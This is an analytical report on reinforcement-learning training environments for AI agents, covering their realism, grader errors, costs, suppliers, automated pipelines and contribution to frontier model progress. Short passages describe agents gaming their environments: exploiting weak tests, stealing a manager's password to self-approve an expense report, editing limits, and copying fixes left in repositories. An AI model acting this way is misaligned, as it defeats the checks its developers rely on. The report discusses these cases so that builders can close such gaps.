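How much these errors reduce agents' capability is still uncertain. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents on long tasks to measure the effect of grader error, and most of the training evidence comes from Qwen models doing mathematics. Some errors do little harm. In one experiment, weak unit tests raised a model's training reward by 8 points without changing its accuracy on new problems, apparently because the model never learned to exploit the tests.

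### Unrealistic environments that work

A simple environment can have a nearly perfect grader, which helps to explain why unrealistic training works so well. The puzzles in *RLVE*, such as sorting lists and solving Sudoku, don't resemble most people's jobs, but training on them improved scores on standard tests of mathematics, programming and logical reasoning. This shows that realism isn't necessary for transfer, but it doesn't show that puzzles can prepare a model for an office job, because the tests also consist of short problems with definite answers.

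In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) compared fictional and real material more directly. They generated a world of invented people, each with an article written from a template. They trained one copy of each model to use a search engine to answer roughly 55,000 questions about this world, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" They trained another copy on the same number of questions, with real Wikipedia articles in place of the fictional ones. The search software and training settings were otherwise the same.

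Skills learned in the fictional world carried over to real articles. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained there improved from 16.2 to 35.4 on FRAMES, a difficult test using recent Wikipedia pages. Training on real material still gave better results on three older tests that used the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia. On those tests, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.7 after training on real material and 52.2 after training on fictional material. On newer tests, the advantage of real material shrank for all four models and disappeared for the two Qwen models.

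Kabra and colleagues think a model can rely partly on memorised facts when it works with real articles but has to search when the articles are invented. They tested this with matched questions about real and invented subjects. Before training, the smaller Qwen model scored 8 points higher on the real ones. The gap grew to 11 points after training on Wikipedia and disappeared after training in the fictional world. Some of the benefit of fictional training may come from longer searches, because the fictional questions could involve up to seven linked relationships, while many of the real ones need only one or two.

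A more complex fictional world can teach models less if it introduces a shortcut. When the researchers added conditions such as a person's hobby, the models learned to paste the whole question into the search engine and match the rarest detail. This worked in training but made them worse at real searches, where they needed to break the question into parts.

Simulated software provides similar evidence. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) had a language model invent an environment's responses instead of running the real program. With equal amounts of training data, models that imitated the simulated rollouts did about as well on two benchmarks as those that imitated real ones, and better on τ²-Bench. But developers can't assume that every simulation is this good. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that nobody had systematically measured how accurately language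 models simulate environments, and a wrong invented response can lead to a wrong reward.

### When realism pays

Realism probably matters most when an agent has to learn something specific to real software. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports on a family of models that operate web browsers. Training on rollouts from replicas of four real websites raised the success rate on the originals from 73.4% to 83.4%. This result is useful to anyone who knows which websites an agent will use, but it doesn't show how much a cruder imitation would have achieved.

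Realistic tasks may also be better training material for programming. *BugPilot* (2025) compares bugs a coding agent created by accident while adding a feature with bugs a model inserted on purpose. A model trained on the accidental bugs scored 2% higher with half as many rollouts. The accidental bugs may have differed in difficulty as well as realism, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

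Judging realism by eye can be misleading. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked software engineers whether a generated bug or a real one was more likely to occur in practice. With the better of two generation methods, the engineers chose the generated bug 61% of the time. Since the real bugs had occurred in practice, the engineers were rating how typical a bug seemed. The researchers didn't train a model to repair the generated bugs, so the study can't show whether seeming typical makes a bug more useful for training.

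*WorkWorlds* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated company, provides the closest comparison between full and simplified versions of one workplace. Two experts each built smaller environments for the same tasks, and agents' pass rates were 8 to 9 points higher in these than in the full company. On one task, auditing a change of supplier, the rate rose from 59% to 87%. Simplifying an environment can evidently remove part of the job, most likely the work of finding the relevant files among many others. But no model was trained in either version, so the comparison measures how hard the tasks are, not how much models would learn from them.

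No published experiment appears to take a realistic workplace, remove its features one at a time and train the same model on each version. The experiment with repaired websites comes closest, but it compares working software with broken software, and the one with a fictional search world changes the questions along with the facts. A decisive test would train models on each version with the same compute and equally reliable graders, then test them in unfamiliar software. It should also compare the versions at equal cost, because a developer could build many simple environments for the price of one detailed replica. One version should keep the nested subtasks and conflicting requirements of office work but present them as an abstract puzzle. If models trained on that version did as well as the others, developers could get most of the benefit of realistic work without imitating the software.

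## Who builds environments, how, and at what cost

An environment that copies an ordinary website costs about $20,000, while a good copy of a product as complex as Slack, the workplace chat program, can cost around $300,000. The sellers include startups that make only environments and older firms that used to supply labelled data. AI companies also build many environments themselves. Most contracts are private, so the public figures come from interviews, news reports and the sellers, who benefit if the market looks large.

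### From labelled data to simulated offices

AI companies were already paying outside firms for training data before they wanted environments. Workers at these firms wrote example answers, ranked a model's responses or corrected its mistakes. Scale AI was one of the largest suppliers, with 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, according to the SemiAnalysis article *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, several of Meta's rivals largely stopped buying from Scale AI because they didn't want Meta to see which data they were requesting.

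That left a gap for other data firms. Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing now sell environments as well as labelled data. They also offer quality control, but a founder told Barber and Denain that the firms' main advantage is having enough people. A developer that suddenly needs thousands of tasks can get them from one of these firms faster than it could hire its own writers.

Specialist startups appeared at the same time. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 by January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. One of the best known, Mechanize, said in its founding announcement that it would build virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". Its environments would include the awkward parts of office work, such as interruptions, colleagues and goals with no clear test of success. In practice it has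 concentrated on software engineering.

Most of these startups keep their environments secret and sell them under exclusive contracts. Prime Intellect publishes its own and runs an Environments Hub where others can publish theirs. It also pays bounties for new environments, including ones based on well-known benchmarks, textbook questions and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

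AI companies buy environments in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a startup's first customer. Having many suppliers should lower prices, and the startups' investors end up paying some of the cost. But managing them takes work, so Anthropic apparently requires most suppliers to use particular sandbox software. OpenAI seems to use fewer suppliers but spend more on data overall. Individual research teams do much of the buying at Google DeepMind.

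Developers are also doing more of the work themselves. This avoids paying a supplier's profit margin and keeps training plans confidential. For tasks in AI research, developers already employ the experts. OpenAI has been building an in-house team for human data, with an internal platform for contractors. Cursor, which makes a code editor, can turn its users' activity into training tasks.

Software companies have a different advantage, because they know exactly how their own products behave. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with the shopping and payment companies Shopify and Stripe. They think these partners probably help create environments or tasks, though the terms aren't public. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it doesn't need to imitate them, and it has made Gmail harder for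 others to copy. The environments a developer can get can thus depend on which companies are willing to deal with it, as well as on how much it can pay.

### The case for thousands of environments

Mechanize set out the reasoning behind its business in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, June 2025), which compares reinforcement learning with language models before GPT-3. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually pretrained a model on general text and then trained it again for each job. GPT-3 could do many jobs given a few examples in its prompt, mainly because it was much larger than earlier models and was trained on much more text. Barnett and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage, because models are trained on a narrow set of tasks and do badly outside it. They expect training across thousands of varied environments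 to produce models that adapt quickly to unfamiliar work.

Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek's R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which at five minutes each would take a person roughly six years of continuous work. The reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Using 1,000 times as much compute would match the scale of a frontier pretraining run. If the number of rollouts and repetitions per task stayed the same, the tasks would have to contain about 6,000 years of human work. The group rounds this up to 10,000 years, which it puts on the same order as the total effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game *GTA V*.

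The number of tasks needed depends on their length. Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, which is enough for a billion five-minute problems, 11 million eight-hour jobs or 550,000 jobs of 160 hours. At the prices buyers reported in early 2026, $200 to $2,000 per task, the eight-hour jobs would cost between $2.2 billion and $22 billion. Repeating tasks more often would reduce the number needed, and Tan and colleagues' finding that 25 repetitions did no significant harm suggests this is possible to some extent. Even so, people are unlikely to write millions of long tasks one by one.

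Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training", in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new program that behaves in exactly the same way. The grader can run both programs and compare the results. Training would start with simple command-line encryption tools and move on to websites, professional software and games. The internet holds a huge amount of software, which developers could reuse much as they reuse text for pretraining.

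They concede that writing thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering, and that programmers rarely have to copy software exactly. They also doubt that replication training alone would automate all work, because a model could become an excellent programmer without learning to manage people or make plans outside software.

Another problem is that a model copying a thousand programs with the same command line and code editor gets a thousand tasks but, by Zhang and colleagues' definition, perhaps only one environment. The tasks would provide plenty of long practice with checkable results, but much less variety in tools and rules than the comparison with GPT-3 requires. The experiments described earlier support the milder claim that more environments help, but models did not suddenly become good at adapting in any of them.

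### Prices and the compute behind them

The most useful public price list comes from Barber and Denain's interviews, published in January 2026. The website figure is originally from SemiAnalysis, and the compute estimate is from Mechanize.

| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
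| A supplier's contract for one quarter | Often six or seven figures |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |
| Compute used to train on one task | About $2,400 |

A developer that pays extra for exclusive rights to an environment gets no better training material than it would under a shared contract. The premium only keeps competitors from getting the same environment, so two developers with equally good environments could report very different spending.

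Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) calculated the $2,400 in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* by valuing computing time at what it could earn if the chips were serving customers instead. They used the $15 per million output tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4. Rollouts on frontier tasks averaged around 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Because Epoch AI had found transcripts growing about fivefold a year, they assumed 500,000 tokens per rollout a year later. They also assumed 64 rollouts per task, as in R1's training, and that a developer would use each task in five training runs.

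- One rollout: 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $7.50
- One training run: $7.50 × 64 = $480
- Five training runs: $480 × 5 = $2,400

With rollouts of 100,000 tokens, the total is $480, which fits their statement that the right price for a task was already around $500 in August 2025.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. Public prices include the seller's profit, and if computing time cost a developer a tenth as much, the total would be $240. Much of an agent's transcript is text it reads, and companies usually charge less for that than for text the model writes. But difficult software jobs can run to millions of tokens, which would raise the total.

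Erdil and colleagues, whose company sells carefully built tasks, argue that a developer facing such compute costs shouldn't buy cheap tasks, because bad tasks waste the compute. They expected developers to be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, and to move away from tasks generated by programs or written by low-paid contractors. The basic point is sound, but how much a developer should pay depends on the share of compute that cheap tasks waste, which Erdil and colleagues don't measure. If a cheap task wastes half of its $2,400 of compute, replacing it with a perfect one would save up to $1,200. If it wastes only 5%, the saving would be up to $120.

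The prices in the interviews were mostly below the forecast, but only five months of the year had passed. Some cheap tasks, such as Sancaktar and colleagues' synthetic coding problems, have also proved to be good training material.

### A billion dollars of environments

The best-known spending figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compared this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026, about double its 2025 spending. A billion dollars is about 5% of $19 billion, though the two figures are for different companies.

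Anthropic's own costs became public when it filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on 26 October 2026 to sell shares. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, which is more than in the previous six months.

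The $1 billion Anthropic discussed spending would be 5.6% of a year's compute and infrastructure spending at the first half's rate, and 2.5% at the third quarter's rate of close to $40 billion a year. Both percentages are probably too low as a comparison with research and training compute alone, because a company with this much revenue must use a lot of its computing to serve customers. If half of the compute went to research and training, the percentages would double. They also depend on Anthropic having spent the $1 billion, and we can't tell from the compute figures whether it did.

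A small share of the budget can still buy a very large number of tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion pays for between 500,000 and 5 million. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of compute per task, training on 500,000 tasks would cost $1.2 billion, and training on 5 million would cost $12 billion, more than Anthropic's whole compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026. A developer that bought only the cheapest tasks might not have enough compute to use them all. Website copies would take up an even smaller share of the budget. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent, and 300 at $20,000 each would cost $6 million.

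The suppliers kept growing during 2026. Bespoke Labs, which builds simulated companies with code, support tickets, email and Slack conversations, announced $40 million of funding in July. According to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026), the investors included people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Two days later, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that makes copies of programs such as Excel, Salesforce and Slack. The price wasn't disclosed, but Deeptune had raised $43 million about three months earlier. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, explains that Mercor's network of experts already wrote tasks and scoring rubrics, while Deeptune made the software in which agents carry out the tasks. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, had invested in Deeptune's funding round, largely with an acquisition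 in mind.

In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value at the time of the Deeptune deal. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says some of the money will pay for more environments. The round also let employees sell shares, so not all of the $750 million is available for building them. Mercor reported annualised revenue of $2 billion in June, up from $1 billion the year before, but that figure covers its whole business and gives little idea of how much customers spend on environments.

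Relying on a shared supplier also has risks. In March, hackers stole an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to Lazarus, the data included records of how Meta builds its reinforcement-learning systems. Foody claimed that every frontier developer had nevertheless bought more from Mercor since the breach.

### Building an environment by hand

Suppose a developer wants its model to learn to file expense reports. Someone first has to decide that the job is worth teaching. Buyers look for work that is both valuable and easy to check, which is why one founder told Barber and Denain that office workflows would "explode" in 2026. An accountant then explains how to match each receipt to a card payment, apply the limit on hotel prices, and ask a manager to approve exceptions. Foody points out that this takes knowledge of both how people generally do a task and how a particular company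 does it. Company-specific knowledge is rarely on the internet, so a model can't easily learn it in pretraining.

Next, engineers build the software. If the agent used a real expense program, it might send real payments, and resetting everything after each rollout would be slow. *Echoverse* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft, recommends rebuilding the application around a database that the developer controls. The agent's actions then have real effects inside the copy, but its mistakes do no harm outside it, and the grader can look up the result in the database instead of interpreting a screenshot.

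Some companies sell tools that shorten this step. HUD's software puts an existing program in a container and adds a server that translates the model's tool calls into clicks and typing. Developers can then run many copies at once. They can also connect several programs. For example, a manager might send a Slack message halfway through the job asking to charge the trip to a different department.

The accountant or another contractor writes the tasks. One task might ask for a report on a simple trip with three receipts, and another might include a missing receipt and a hotel bill above the limit. One founder thought knowledge of the field and skill at writing prompts matter more for this work than experience in machine learning. The tasks should cover a range of difficulty without large gaps and share some skills, so what the model learns on the easy trip helps with the harder one.

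Each task also needs a grader. A program can check that the report has the correct total, department and approver, while a rubric might be better for judging a written explanation of the missing receipt. A grader that checked only the total would accept a report charged to the wrong department, so builders have to anticipate what could go wrong as well as define a correct result.

The builders then look for ways the agent could cheat. It might be able to find the manager's password and approve its own report, or edit the hotel limit. Coding agents have found similar ways to cheat, such as copying the fix from a later version of the code that the builders had left in the repository. Barber and Denain's interviewees said it takes many rounds of testing to close such gaps.

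Finally, builders run a current model on each task many times to measure its pass rate, and adjust or drop tasks that are too easy or too hard. They have to repeat this step for each new model.

Several interviewees said that managing this process is harder than finding experts. For example, someone has to check for tasks that contractors may have had a chatbot write. One founder said that only the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue.

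At the prices in the table, a $20,000 website copy with 200 tasks at $500 each costs $120,000 in total, and the tasks account for five-sixths of that. For a $300,000 copy of Slack with 300 tasks at $1,000 each, the software and the tasks cost the same. Cheaper software alone would cut the total by at most one-sixth in the first case and half in the second. Larger savings require automating the creation of tasks and graders too.

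### From pull requests to tasks

Programming was the easiest place to start, because programmers have already published millions of problems along with solutions and tests. The pipeline behind SWE-rebench, one of the open collections of repair tasks, makes use of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, usually with a description of what it fixes. Kourabi and Patel describe how the pipeline works:

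1. It collects about 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 repositories whose licences allow reuse.
2. It keeps those that the project accepted, that describe the problem well, that change more than one file, and that add or change tests.
3. A language model reads the project's instructions and configuration files and writes a recipe for installing it, including the right version of Python and the command that runs the tests.
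4. The pipeline builds the project in a container and runs the tests before and after the accepted change. At least one test has to fail before the change and pass afterwards, and no test that passed before may fail.

This leaves 21,336 tasks, or about one for every 21 pull requests. Most pull requests don't meet the strict criteria, so the 95% that drop out aren't a measure of the language model's failure rate. The number of tasks also depends on how much further filtering a user wants. Song and colleagues list only 6,542 for the same collection.

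The last step proves that a correct repair passes the tests, but it can't prove that every wrong repair fails them. The automated attack on R2E-Gym's tests, described in the previous section, exploited this weakness. A pipeline can therefore produce thousands of tasks that pass its own checks without completing the hardest part of quality control, which is making sure the tests reject wrong repairs.

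SWE-smith avoids the shortage of suitable pull requests by creating new bugs in working code. It uses a model to introduce subtle errors or undo real improvements, makes mechanical changes such as swapping the branches of an if-statement, and combines several small bugs into a larger one. It keeps only bugs that make at least one existing test fail. A developer with private repositories could use both approaches on the same code, and Kourabi and Patel think frontier developers probably do something similar. They also believe some buyers have acquired failed startups for their private code.

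DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Commissioning the same number at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost about $5 million to $49 million. Pipelines that draw tasks from GitHub have made a large number of coding tasks a less reliable sign of effort or expense.

### Environments written by models

Other pipelines start from material that was never meant for agents. SCALER, developed by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, makes environments out of programming problems. These are convenient because a typical problem already has a clear statement, limits on input size, and a solution that computes the right answer for any valid input. If a program generates new inputs, the known solution can supply the answers for the grader, and larger inputs make harder problems. For a problem about the cheapest route between cities, the pipeline can produce a map with five cities or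 fifty, run the known solution, and ask the model to find the cost by reasoning.

CodeGym turns the same kind of material into tools, and AgentScaler also builds simulated environments for tool use. A simulated airline booking system, for example, needs invented flights and passengers, and functions that search or change them. Because each function's effects are known, a grader can compare the final records with those that a correct series of actions would have produced.

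Qwen-AgentWorld replaces the program with a model that imitates the environment. When the agent tries to cancel a booking, the model writes the reply that a real system might give. This approach can quickly cover new kinds of software, but the model's replies have to stay consistent with everything that has happened. If it confirms a cancellation and later shows the booking as active, the agent may fail even if its actions were correct. Ordinary code would make the same mistake every time, so someone could find and fix it.

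Zeng, Ivison and colleagues were much less optimistic about automation in November 2025, after finding that language models couldn't yet write the *RLVE* environments reliably. These environments are hard to write because the problem generator, difficulty setting and grader have to work together. A grader with a small mistake could reward wrong answers thousands of times, and raising the difficulty setting wouldn't help if the generator made problems larger but no harder.

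Several later projects, including *ReSyn* and CodeGym, have nevertheless trained models successfully in environments that language models wrote. In July 2026, *Echoverse* cited several recent pipelines that had produced hundreds of environments and thousands of checkable tasks.

These results contradict the earlier finding less than they appear to. SCALER and CodeGym start from problems that already have solutions, which removes one of the most error-prone steps. Automatic checks also contributed much to the results in CodeGym and in the website experiment from the previous section. Models still made many bad environments, but developers had become better at finding and fixing them.

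*Echoverse* continues this checking during training. A graded rollout becomes training material for the model if the agent really failed, or exposes a defect in the environment if the fault lies there. This seems a sensible response to the problem that Zeng and colleagues found, since a good agent will explore parts of an environment that its builder never tested. A direct update to their finding would have a current model write an environment from scratch, as in their study, and have experts check the results. Today's models would probably do much better than those of late 2025, but the published pipelines measure performance on an easier task.

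Commercial developers also still relied on people. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that humans wrote most scoring rubrics and that AI companies mainly bought data made by people, although some startups were trying to have models write the rubrics. The balance may have shifted by November, when Foody said that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. That comparison probably leaves out the experts Mercor pays as contractors, and Foody doesn't say how much of the AI use goes into building environments. Still, it suggests that even a company that sells human expertise now relies heavily on compute to produce what it sells.

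### Compute spent before training starts

Developers can use compute to produce more environments by having models write them, check them and measure their difficulty. The figure for the final training run usually includes very little of that compute.

The amount can be substantial. The worked example in the first section had 10,000 tasks, a model with 17 billion active parameters and rollouts of 50,000 tokens, and the training run used 4.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Suppose that a pipeline produced those tasks, and that only one candidate in eight had a suitable difficulty, close to the share that Lu and colleagues found in public mathematics collections. The developer would need 80,000 candidates. Testing each one with eight rollouts of the same model would take:

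- Tokens: 80,000 × 8 × 50,000 = 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>
- Compute: 2 × 1.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

Testing the tasks takes a quarter as much compute as the training run, not counting writing the environments, repairing them or searching for exploits. A larger model might do those jobs, using more compute per token. If the tasks were used in five training runs, the testing would add only about 5% to the compute for each, although the developer would probably have to measure the difficulty again as the model improved.

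A supplier may also do this work on its own computers. The developer then pays for it in the price of the tasks, and the compute never appears in the developer's accounts. Two training runs with the same FLOP count could therefore depend on very different amounts of earlier computing.

Compute can't yet replace everything that goes into building an environment. An automated pipeline can generate many variations on public programming problems, but it can't reproduce how a particular hospital handles insurance claims unless someone provides the records or explains the procedure. As automated production improves, this private knowledge will likely make up a larger share of what developers have to buy.

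## How much environments have contributed to frontier progress

The controlled experiments on environments used models much smaller than those at the frontier. For the largest models, the evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own training, research on how much data and algorithms have each contributed, and changes in the overall pace of progress. This evidence makes a good case that better environments have driven part of recent progress, but it isn't enough to estimate precisely how much.

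### What developers report

The most direct statement comes from Alibaba, which in February 2026 released Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, most of the model's gains over the Qwen3 series in post-training (all training after pretraining) came from scaling up virtually every reinforcement-learning task and environment the team could think of. The team says it focused on making environments harder and more general rather than on particular benchmarks.

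The announcement supports this with a chart of general skill as an agent, which averages each model's rank on five benchmarks. Among the six models compared, Qwen3.5 has an average rank of 2.6, and the older Qwen3-Max-Thinking has 5.0. Average ranks don't show how far apart the models are, and a model's rank can fall just because a competitor improves. The scores in the same announcement are more informative. The table shows both models' scores on these five benchmarks and five others.

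| Benchmark | In the chart? | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Qwen3.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V4 | Yes | 67.7 | 72.9 | +5.2 |
| VITA-Bench | Yes | 40.9 | 49.7 | +8.8 |
| DeepPlanning | Yes | 28.7 | 34.3 | +5.6 |
| Toolathlon | Yes | 18.8 | 38.3 | +19.5 |
| MCP-Mark | Yes | 33.5 | 46.1 | +12.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | No | 22.5 | 52.5 | +30.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 75.3 | 76.4 | +1.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | No | 85.9 | 83.6 | −2.3 |
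| AIME 2026 | No | 93.3 | 91.3 | −2.0 |
| IMOAnswerBench | No | 83.9 | 80.9 | −3.0 |

Qwen3.5 improved most at long tasks that use tools and got slightly worse at competition mathematics and short coding problems. This fits the team's explanation, since new environments for agents should help most with agent tasks. A stronger base model probably isn't the main cause, because Alibaba Cloud says Qwen3.5's base model performs about as well as that of Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters. If so, most of the difference must have come from post-training.

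But the team also built a new reinforcement-learning system for post-training that it says runs three to five times as fast, which would let the same chips generate several times as many rollouts. The announcement doesn't give the reinforcement-learning compute for either model, so some of the gain may have come from more rollouts rather than better environments. The team said it would publish more results on scaling in a technical report.

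Task counts from other developers don't show how much environments contributed to progress either. DeepSeek used GitHub tasks on a large scale to train V3.2, but the number of tasks doesn't show how much worse the model would have been with half as many.

Companies with closed models reveal less. The three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* cover AI's share of research work, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute, but not the number or variety of training environments. When Claude Mythos Preview did much better than earlier models, Anthropic credited human research and said the details were too sensitive to publish, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026). That research could have produced a better way to build environments, a change to pretraining or something else.

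### An experiment that could separate the causes

Alibaba changed the base model, the training system and the environments together, so its scores can't show what each contributed. To find out, a developer could train copies of one base model with the same algorithm on an old and a new collection of environments, using a smaller and a larger amount of compute for each. Suppose the four copies got these scores on held-out environments:

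| | Less compute | More compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old environments | 40 | 44 |
| New environments | 46 | 60 |

Changing the environments and increasing compute together raises the score from 40 to 60. If we change the environments first, they add 6 of the 20 points, or 30%. If we increase compute first, they add 16 points, or 80%. Both figures are correct, because the new environments add more points when the model has enough compute to use them. If a developer published only the scores of 40 and 60, readers couldn't tell how much the environments added in either case.

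This kind of effect is likely in practice, because additional rollouts keep helping a model for longer when it has more tasks. If so, no single percentage could describe how much environments contributed. The experiment would still show that, with the larger amount of compute, the developer would have lost 16 points by keeping the old environments.

### Better data or better algorithms

Researchers often express improvements in training as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement. Epoch AI's best guess is that better software makes training about ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. People usually call this algorithmic progress, but it includes better data and, in principle, better environments. However, Epoch AI warns that existing estimates don't fully capture post-training.

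A gain of ten times a year would compound to a millionfold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms alone could account for this, because the two models have fairly similar designs. It thinks better data explains much of the gain and credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for that view. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web text. They now process their data heavily, generate some of it with other models and aim it at the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. Epoch AI adds that models had recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger training runs.

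Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, tested how much data and model design each contribute to progress in pretraining. Their experiment, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, combined seven model recipes with seven text datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a small collection of pages linked on Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han trained small models with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

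At the largest scale, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was worth 12.0 times as much compute. Switching to the 2025 model recipe was worth 3.7 times as much. Because the gains are multipliers, logarithms give the fairest way to divide the credit:

log 12.0 / (log 12.0 + log 3.7) ≈ 0.66

By this measure, data was responsible for about two-thirds of the improvement. But the two gains don't fully combine. Patel and Han found that changing both together brought a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains (12.0 × 3.7) gives 44 times. They call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in test scores. That result applies to scores, not to the compute savings, which clearly overlap or change with scale.

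Patel and Han's experiment covers only pretraining, so it can't show how much environments have contributed. They point out that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. They also didn't test synthetic text or material written by experts, and most of their datasets were different selections from the same web crawl. Their largest runs used less than a hundredth of the compute used in the DeepSWE-Preview training run. Larger models may depend less on careful filtering, and Patel and Han think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

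In one of their results, the Pile, which was deliberately varied to include code, patents and medical papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The tests mostly used ordinary English prose, so they probably didn't measure what models learned from the extra variety. A broad set of environments could also score poorly on a benchmark that covers only one kind of work.

### Gains that depend on scale

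*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) offers another explanation for the large measured gains: some innovations save more compute at larger scales. Epoch AI describes one of the paper's comparisons, between the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the older LSTM. Switching to the Transformer was equivalent to using 6.3 times as much compute at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP.

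*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F, with a straight line:

C = k × log F + b

An innovation that raises b lifts the whole line, so it saves the same factor of compute at every scale. The paper's main estimate of algorithmic progress assumes that every innovation works this way. An innovation that raises k makes the line steeper. If the old and new lines cross at compute F<sub>0</sub>, the compute-equivalent gain is

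gain = (F / F<sub>0</sub>)<sup>k<sub>new</sub>/k<sub>old</sub> − 1</sup>

The two Transformer results imply an exponent of about 0.42. Extending the line to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP gives a roughly 14,000-fold gain. Epoch AI puts the total above 20,000-fold when it includes other innovations. Most of that comes from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers achieved much of their apparent algorithmic progress by applying a few old ideas at larger scale.

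The extrapolation is enormous, since the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests another reading of the result: developers may have found methods that favour large training runs because they were scaling up compute at the time. With less compute, they might have found different methods.

The value of environments probably depends on scale too. Suppose a model can train on a small or a large collection of environments, and its pass rate follows the S-shaped curve from Khatri and colleagues with B = 2. Both runs start at 20% and have the same C<sub>mid</sub>, but the ceiling is 60% with the small collection and 70% with the large one.

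| Compute used on the large collection | Pass rate | Compute the small collection would need | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C<sub>mid</sub> | 45% | 1.3 × C<sub>mid</sub> | 1.3 |
| 1.8 × C<sub>mid</sub> | 58% | 4.6 × C<sub>mid</sub> | 2.6 |
| 2 × C<sub>mid</sub> | 60% | No amount is enough | Unlimited |

The large collection of environments seems only slightly better at first. With twice as much compute, it takes the model to a level that the small collection can never quite reach. Any claim that better environments are "worth" a certain amount of compute therefore needs to specify the amount of compute used in the comparison.

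### Driving the trend or beating it

Better environments can account for much of AI progress without making it faster than before. If a company's models improve by 10 points a year and 4 of those points come from better environments, then environments account for 40% of the progress. If the company improves its environments just as much next year, its models will gain another 10 points. Without that work, they would gain only 6.

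In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that better environments would drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two. But he thought they had probably done the same in late 2024 and 2025, so the trend already included improvements of this kind. He was responding to the view that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning with very poor environments, and that capabilities would jump once they got good ones.

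Greenblatt argued that steady trends come from many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them. If those advances stopped, progress would fall below the trend. Greenblatt counted perhaps two advances in 20 years large enough to break the trend: deep learning at scale and the scaling up of pretraining. That suggests roughly one per decade, although a rate based on two events is very uncertain.

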